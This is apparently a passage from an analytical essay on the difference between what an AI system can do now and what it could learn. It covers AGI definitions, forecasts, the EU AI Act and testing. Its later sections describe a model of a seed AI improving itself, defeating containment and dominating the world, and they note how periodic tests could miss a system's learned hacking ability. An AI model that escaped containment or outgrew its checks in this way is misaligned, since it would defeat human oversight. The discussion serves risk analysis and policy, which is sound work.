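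LeCun criticizes current language models with a remark that fits this compromise. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget as holding that intelligence is what you do when you don't know what to do. This rules out stored knowledge as the mark of intelligence, but it still describes something a system does, which an examiner can observe today. In the same article, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says that seven years earlier he would probably have called the present models AGI, but that they still lack the ability to learn from experience. People may have noticed what their old idea of AGI left out, or they may have raised the standard once machines met it.

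The compromise doesn't cover potential that is several steps away from the skill. The school-leaver needs only a course to learn wiring, but a newborn must first learn to understand speech, then to talk, then perhaps to read, and each step makes the next one possible. A seed AI that can already follow a lesson has a present ability, in the full sense, to learn wiring. But if it must first discover that solid objects exist, then saying it can learn wiring is a prediction that it will become the kind of system that could follow a lesson.

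Competence and potential therefore differ partly in degree, depending on how many steps remain, how long they take and how much of the work somebody else has to do.

### Five cases

The table applies a pure competence view, which counts only the jobs and other tasks a system can do now, and a pure learning view, which counts only what it could learn to do.

| Case | Can do now | Can learn | Generally intelligent on the competence view? | On the learning view? |
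|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Almost no tasks | A very wide range, over many years | No | Yes |
| Adult who never studied medicine | Ordinary adult tasks and perhaps one job | Many other jobs, perhaps including medicine | Yes for basic abilities, no for most jobs | Yes |
| Untrained network with its training code | No useful tasks | What its data and design allow | No | Depends on what counts as the system |
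| Frozen expert | Nearly every job | Only within a session | Yes | No |
| Seed AI | Few tasks | A very wide range | No | Yes |

The adult is the easiest case. Nobody thinks an accountant has less general intelligence because she cannot treat pneumonia. A competence view can account for this only if it measures general intelligence by basic abilities or some other modest range of tasks. Her lack of medical training is then irrelevant on either view.

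The frozen expert is a problem for the learning view. People can lose much of their ability to learn without losing the rest of their intelligence. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he could still talk and reason, and scored above average on intelligence tests. It would be strange to call him unintelligent. However, he had learned in the past and could still improve at some physical skills, so he is not an exact match for a machine that never learned anything during use.

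The competence view, which judges general intelligence by what a system can already do, puts a healthy newborn in the same category as an inanimate object, and a seed AI in the same category as a program that will never improve. It can distinguish the members of either pair only by adding a measurement of learning potential.

People seem to call someone "intelligent" if that person is very good at either learning tasks or doing them, or probably will be. This usage matches neither the view that intelligence is only the ability to learn nor the view that it is only the ability to do tasks. We rarely notice that either ability is enough, because most people we meet have both.

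### Which thing has the potential in an untrained network

In the third case, several different things could be "the system". *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, by Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), treats the boundary of a system as something the analyst chooses. In one example, Bob is a poor judge of safe driving but has an excellent record in a car that warns him of danger. We can treat Bob as the driver and the warnings as his tool, or Bob and the warning system together as the driver. We can similarly divide a neural network into its parameters, its architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and the computer that runs it.

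The same paper distinguishes learning from being improved. Alice learns physics if she reads a textbook and updates her own knowledge, but not if she answers questions better only because someone has upgraded her search engine. By this standard, a frozen image model that mistakes a panda for a gibbon doesn't learn when engineers fine-tune it, because other people make the correction. A child who hears "that's a panda" can correct herself.

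We can find out where a potential to learn lies by replacing one part, keeping the others and checking whether the learning still succeeds. Researchers do something similar when they remove a component from a trained system to see what it contributes.

Training usually works about as well if we replace the untrained parameters with another set of random numbers of the same kind, so the particular numbers contribute almost nothing. A file of them is like the earth in Aristotle's example, which is not yet potentially a statue because it must first become bronze. It therefore seems wrong to say that the file could learn chess.

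Whether a network, its training code and its computer could still learn a task if different people ran them depends on the design. Any competent team could start the training code for AlphaZero, supply the rules of shogi and leave it to play practice games against itself and correct its own mistakes. It is therefore reasonable to say that the network, code and computer together can learn shogi. The code for training a language model also needs a large collection of text. If an ordinary collection is enough, most of the potential to learn still belongs to the combination, but if the result depends on staff who choose the examples, notice failures and change the settings, some of it belongs to them.

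We should not credit a network with everything its makers could build from it. If a laboratory's staff could replace the network with a quite different one and still produce a system that performs the task, the laboratory has the wider potential. For example, when DeepMind turned matrix multiplication into a game, its researchers supplied the idea that let an AlphaZero-style learner work on the problem.

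People also need help to learn. An electrician's apprentice relies on her instructors and on a century of other people's discoveries. But she could learn from any decent college, which a doorstop could not. The more general the help a learner needs, and the less anyone has to redesign the learner, the more of the potential belongs to the learner.

### What "can learn" has to specify

The word "can" is ambiguous outside AI too. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis explains that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context decides which ones. His example is speaking Finnish. An ape can't speak it because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can, relative to his anatomy, but he can't relative to his anatomy and his education, because he has never learned the language. Both statements about Lewis are true,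 but an argument goes wrong if it switches from one sense of "can" to the other partway through.

The claim that a seed AI can do any job may likewise be true given the seed's design but false given what it has learned so far. Two people who disagree about the claim may be judging it by different facts.

Brian Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, finds gaps in Lewis's account. If "compatible" means free from logical contradiction, then an ape's speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about its larynx, since only the laws of nature prevent it. The account also allows irrelevant facts. Garrett's speaking Finnish is compatible with Donald Trump's being President, but it would be absurd to conclude that Garrett can speak Finnish relative to that fact. So a useful claim about learning must hold the laws of nature fixed and include the facts that affect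 whether the learning succeeds.

We can find those facts by leaving out one condition at a time and seeing which absurd claims become true.

| Condition left out | What would then count as able to learn anything |
|---|---|
| The range of tasks, with a pass mark | AlphaZero, if "anything" quietly means board games |
| Time, data and computation | A program that tries every possible program |
| Outside help | An empty computer with a team of programmers |
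| What the system retains | A system that forgets each job before it starts the next |

A definite claim therefore specifies, roughly, which tasks the system would learn from its present state, how well it would learn them, with how much time, data and computation, with what kind of help, and how long it would remain able to do them. It should also include how often the learning would succeed. Lewis points out that people sometimes fail, through bad luck, at things they are able to do, so one failed training run doesn't show that the system can't learn the tasks.

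One might claim that the school-leaver could learn any one of twenty trades to the level of a qualified worker in four years at an ordinary college, with a 90% chance of success, and keep the skill for as long as she practised it. A seed AI's makers might claim that it could learn any 1,000 of Nilsson's jobs in a month each, from the manuals and instructors that people use, and retain all those skills for five years. Their claim might be wrong, but its meaning would be clear.

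Whether a seed AI could learn a task doesn't depend on what happens later. Lewis argues that a person can do something even if it is already true that he won't. Similarly, if a company deletes its seed AI before teaching it anything, the system could still have learned.

### What the conditions settle

Stating the conditions answers the objection that potential is too easy to have, because an empty computer with no programmers satisfies none of the interesting claims. It also removes the apparent conflict between "she can be a doctor" and "she can't treat this patient". For an untrained network, the speaker has to list the help it would need, which makes it much harder to credit the network with the laboratory's work.

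They do not determine how wide a range deserves the word "general". Suppose one seed can learn 1,000 jobs in a year each, and another can learn 100 jobs in a day each. The first can learn more jobs and the second learns faster, so we can rank them only by deciding how much breadth is worth compared with speed. Wang similarly warns that some systems may have no definite order of intelligence, and that no single test will ever settle the matter. Even if one seed were better in every respect, someone would still have to choose how much potential counts as general.

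The conditions also don't settle whether to call a system "intelligent" before it has learned. Garrett recounts an objection by the philosopher James Van Cleve about a man menaced by a crocodile. Telling the man that he can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others doesn't answer his question. But his situation determines which facts are relevant, because he needs to escape now and nothing he might learn next year will help. Someone with a burst pipe also needs help now, so a seed's potential to learn plumbing later is no use to them. But for someone choosing which system to train for the next ten years, that potential may be the most important fact about the seed.

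Someone who uses "AGI" to mark the arrival of a new workforce therefore has good reason to wait for competence, while counting potential makes sense for someone who uses it to identify the kind of mind that could become one. Even if they agree on every condition and so expect the same behaviour from the seed, they will apply the word differently. Describing the seed's competence and learning potential separately would serve them both.

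## What the difference changes in forecasts and rules

Distinguishing what a seed AI can do from what it could learn splits a forecast of "AGI" into at least two dates, one for when a general learner exists that could learn most jobs and one for when AI can do most jobs. Regulators also have a choice between acting when a system could learn to do something dangerous and waiting until it can do it.

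### A worked example with two dates

Suppose a laboratory builds a general learner at the start of 2030. It can learn any of the 1,500 jobs on Nilsson's list in two years, and the laboratory has enough computers and teachers to train it for 300 jobs at once. The first 300 jobs are ready at the start of 2032, and another 300 follow every two years. The system can do 900 jobs, more than half the list, in 2036 and all of them in 2040. One person could say that AGI arrived in 2030 and another that it arrived in 2036 without disagreeing about any fact.

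The second date is the first date plus the training time multiplied by the number of batches. The table shows how much the second date can vary if the learner always arrives at the start of 2030.

| Training time per job | Jobs learned at once | Can do more than half the jobs | Can do all the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30 | 2082 | 2130 |
| 2 years | 300 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 2 years | 1,500 | 2032 | 2032 |
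| 1 month | 300 | April 2030 | June 2030 |

The example assumes that the system forgets nothing and that lessons exist for every occupation. It also counts occupations instead of workers. If half of all employees worked in 200 occupations, the laboratory could teach the system those first and reach half of all work by 2032.

The two dates could also come in the opposite order. Developers might train frozen models for one job after another until AI could do most work, even though no model could learn a new job by itself. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that AI may not need to learn as people do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, paraphrases him as saying that the difference is an interesting puzzle but probably doesn't matter.

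Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gave a reason to doubt this. A biologist had told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because it would not be worthwhile to build a separate training system for the way each laboratory prepares its slides and for every other small task. If most jobs are full of such tasks, AI will need to be able to learn on the job before it can do most work.

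### Pooling what the copies learn

If copies learned different jobs and then combined their knowledge, as Patel suggests, the example would end with one system that knew all 1,500 jobs, instead of 1,500 copies that knew one each. An employer who only wants an electrician would hardly notice, but a single system that knew law, medicine and engineering might solve problems that separate specialists would miss.

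Second, pooling what copies learn could shorten the training for each job. Suppose a job takes 4,000 hours of practice, or about two working years for a person. If 100 copies practise it and share everything perfectly, each needs 40 hours. Patel (2025) concluded that a system with this ability might quickly become superintelligent in effect, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

Some experience is harder to divide among copies. A thousand copies on a thousand farms would learn a lot about soil in one summer, but they would all see the same year's weather. In a more extreme example, a reader of Patel's December post commented that nobody can send 1,000 copies to learn from 1,000 different wars.

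Patel expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but the next thousand would learn less that was new, and the millionth might learn nothing important that the others had missed. If their combined knowledge grew with the square root of the number of copies, going from a thousand copies to a million would multiply that knowledge by about 32 instead of 1,000.

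When Patel put the argument to Ilya Sutskever in November 2025, Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but said that its speed was hard to predict. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. He also said that an AI worker might be very efficient, but "the world is just really big" and its parts move at different speeds. A system might therefore learn in a week how to run a factory that takes two years to build. This adds a third date, when AI is doing most of the work.

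Sutskever also doubted that one company's model would learn everything. He expected companies to specialise, because a company that had spent a huge amount learning to handle lawsuits would have a lead that others might not bother to close. Patel objected that a company with a human-like learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way.

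People disagree about how much the friction would matter. Patel's December post quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly and argues that AGI could do whatever they do to fit in. Patel adds that an AI could read a company's files in minutes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, however, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Byrnes's comparison is strongest for office work, because an immigrant surgeon usually needs a licence before practising, and an AI surgeon probably would too.

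### How forecasting questions are worded

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

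In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give median answers of 2047 for the first milestone and 2116 for the second. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

The 69-year gap is strange, because machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey's instructions were to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. The wording probably made people imagine different things. Sarma and colleagues note that wording effects can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

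Both of the survey's milestones are mainly about competence, and a collection of specialised machines could meet either one. But the phrase "could be built" makes the second, later milestone partly about potential. If a general learner could become a cheap and excellent worker in any occupation after training, someone might argue that it met that milestone on the day it arrived, before any training.

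The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions about AGI, each with four tests that one system must pass. For "weakly general" AI, the system must hold a convincing written conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a mathematics exam for school-leavers, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The last test limits the system's experience, so it measures learning, though of only one game.

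The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write computer programs, and assemble a model car from instructions. These tests measure competence, so a frozen model attached to a good robot could pass them all. But doing most work requires much more than passing these four tests, so both Metaculus questions could resolve well before the second date. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for such questions have shortened from about fifty years to about five.

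Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines AGI as AI that "could readily perform" all cognitive tasks, a definition between competence and potential. "Readily" means that organizations that made it a priority could profitably do the engineering and reorganize their work within a year.

If training counts as part of that engineering, a seed that needs a month to learn each office job would meet Davidson's definition immediately. One that needs two years would not meet it until it had done some of the learning. The definition also applies to each task separately, so AI could count as able to "readily perform" all of them long before anyone had enough computers to train it for them all.

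| Question | What has to happen | Which date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task | Competence, at more than most work |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor | Machines could be built for every occupation | Competence, or potential if read literally |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests, including learning a game | Competence at a few tasks |
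| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests | Competence at a few tasks |
| Davidson | Organizations could get AI to do every cognitive task within a year | Learning potential, with a time limit |

A forecaster could predict exactly when a general learner will first exist and still score poorly on all of these questions, because none of them is only about that date.

### The latest forecasts

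Forecast timelines for AI became much shorter in the autumn of 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026, "Time Until What?") distinguishes several milestones that people mean by "timelines", including AI with a particular set of abilities, effects on the physical world, and AI taking over AI research. A forecaster might expect these milestones to come within months of one another or decades apart.

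Sutskever has made the clearest forecast about learning. In November 2025 he gave five to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045, for a system that can learn as well as a human and becomes superhuman as a result. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had a model that updated its parameters as it read. Sutskever had not commented, so the report is weak evidence that he has changed his forecast.

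In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was a video editor who, after six months, understands what Patel and his audience like. Six months after making that forecast, he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

By November 2026, Patel expected AIs to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). This is a very demanding forecast of competence. He thought AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and that the automated researchers would then quickly produce the rest of the progress.

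A year earlier, Patel had found this route "super implausible". He could not see how an AI that lacked a child's ability to learn would discover the learning method that people had sought for decades. A reader had replied that the AI only needed to speed up the usual research, so that five to 15 years of progress took one to three. Patel's newer argument is similar. He points out that a computer can check many results in AI research, as it can in mathematics, where AI had recently become extremely good.

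Patel has not concluded that present models can learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor". He used to expect the general learner to come first and produce competence at everything else, but he now expects competence at one job, AI research, to produce the general learner.

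Shane Legg's forecast has two stages, both defined by what a system can do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A full AGI can also match exceptional achievements, such as a new scientific theory. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In September 2026, CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* reported that he was still comfortable with a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his figure to 65 percent. Its article uses only the term "AGI", but he probably meant minimal AGI.

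Legg's test for minimal AGI may require learning as well. A system has to pass a broad set of ordinary cognitive tasks, and then teams with full access to it must search for months without finding a weakness. A frozen model could fail this second part, because a team could teach it something one day and find the next day that it had kept nothing.

Demis Hassabis also appears to include both kinds of ability. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and that in April he listed continuous learning among the remaining problems.

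One person's forecast can contain dates that are far apart. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo gives the intelligence explosion more than a 50 percent chance by the same deadline.

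| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date | What it is a forecast of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | November 2025 | About 2030 to 2045 | A system that learns as well as a human |
| Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | Competence at the level of the best experts in every field |
| Legg | November 2026 | 65% by 2028 | Probably competence at typical cognitive tasks |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | Human-level AI, which he thinks needs continuous learning |
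| Erdil | November 2026 | Median of 2040 | Full automation |

Sutskever's range and Legg's date could both be right, even though they look far apart. A system that does typical tasks well might arrive in 2028, and one that learns new tasks as well as a person might follow in 2035.

### Seed AI in a model of catastrophe

Analysts of AI risk have treated the arrival of a seed as an event of its own. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, describe a sequence of five steps:

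1. People create a seed AI that can improve its own software or hardware.
2. It improves itself, leading to a series of more intelligent AIs.
3. One or more of these become superintelligent.
4. The superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world.
5. It uses that power in a way that causes a catastrophe.

They also drew a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures could cause an accident. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, someone creates a seed AI, attempts to contain it fail, people fail to give it safe goals, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nobody can deter it.

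Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities. As an illustration, if each of the six conditions had an independent 1 in 2 chance of being met, the chance of a catastrophe would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Building a seed would raise it to 1 in 32, even though the system might not yet be able to do anything dangerous. The conditions probably affect one another, but the example shows why someone concerned with risk would care about when a seed is first built.

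The separate step also gives people more opportunities to intervene. Review boards could stop a project before it creates a seed. After that, built-in limits could prevent the system from starting to improve itself. Later, other AIs might restrain it.

In this tree, "seed AI" means a self-improver, so the tree leaves out general learners that never redesign themselves, such as Patel's pooled copies. An updated tree could include them by counting new lessons stored in a model's parameters as software improvements, or by adding a separate branch.

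### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition is based on what a model can already do, so a new seed AI might not meet it until it had learned a range of tasks.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is a reasonable proxy for the capabilities of language models, which have tended to improve with more training. A company can also estimate this number before training begins.

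The proxy works badly for a seed that learns efficiently. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain uses the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. A machine that needed the same number of operations to learn everything a person learns would use about a thirtieth of the Act's figure.

Computation is harder to count when a system keeps learning after release. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes computation that developers use to improve a model before deployment. Suppose a seed used 3 × 10²³ operations in training, and 1,000 customers each run a copy that uses another 3 × 10²² to learn on the job. Together, the copies use three times the threshold, but they do so entirely after release.

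The European Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this by treating the original developer's later training as part of the same model's life. They also suggest that another company becomes responsible for a model it modifies using more than a third of the original computation, but each customer in the example used only a tenth.

The Act does give learning potential some weight. The Commission can decide that a model has systemic risk for other reasons, and the criteria include the model's "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". But these criteria apply only to models that already count as general-purpose.

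For high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, the Act lets developers describe in advance how a system will change as it learns. Changes within that description do not require a new assessment. This suits a program that gradually adapts to one employer's records, but the maker of a seed AI could not list everything it might learn.

### What a test on release day can miss

Unlike a frozen model, a system that keeps learning may soon differ from the one that testers examined.

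Suppose regulators consider a system dangerous if it scores 50 or more on a hacking test. If a system scores 20 on release and gains 5 points a month from its work, it will reach 50 after six months. If it is next tested a year after release, it will score 80 and will have been over the limit for six months. Testing one copy may also reveal little about another that has been doing a different job.

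Pooling would make a yearly test even less useful. If 1,000 copies worked around the clock and shared everything they learned, they would gain 2,000 hours of experience, about one person's working year, every two hours. By the next annual test they would have more than 4,000 working years of experience. Regulators could instead require a new test after a set amount of learning, or before anyone merges the lessons from different copies. They could also require developers to keep the earlier version so they can go back to it.

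### Acting on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A few days earlier, METR had estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

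This is a precedent for acting on something other than present skill, though it concerns a whole laboratory's progress rather than one system's learning potential. Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers and suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. According to Anthropic figures that Patel quotes, the company's Claude models "led" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

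Leading work may not be the same as automating it. If the two are the same, a rule that takes effect at 50 percent would not have applied in August, while a straight line through the two figures would reach 50 percent in about February 2027. A rule based on the trend would therefore give about six months' warning, but it could also impose burdens for something that never happens.

The company also has to judge its own expectations. Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold, but another company with the same evidence might prefer to forecast slower progress. Regulators could test a present skill, but to check an expectation they would need access to unreleased models and internal data.

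### The cost of regulating potential

A rule based on potential would need a way to recognise a dangerous learner before it had learned anything dangerous. Suppose 1,000 research projects are building new kinds of learning system, and five of them could become dangerous. A screening test catches all five but also flags 10 percent of the others. Regulators would have to investigate about 105 projects, about 100 of them harmless. If each investigation took six months, the rule would delay harmless projects by about 50 years in total.

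Much of that burden would fall on small companies and universities, because early-stage learners can be cheap to build. Barrett and Baum expected review boards to have trouble judging which research was risky, and pointed out that a national board could not review work in other countries and might overlook secret projects. A strict rule in one country could therefore push the research to other countries.

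A more thorough test might create the danger it was meant to detect, because the surest way to find out whether a seed could learn to design a biological weapon is to try to teach it. Testers could instead use a harmless task that seemed to need similar abilities, but they would have to show that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

Developers would also have a reason to make their systems look like poor learners, or to release frozen models instead. Frozen models might be safer, but users would lose much of the benefit of a system that improves at its job. A less restrictive rule would let developers release a seed after testing what it can already do, but require them to limit and record what it learns afterwards. Regulators would still need some estimate of the seed's potential to decide how much it could learn before the next test.
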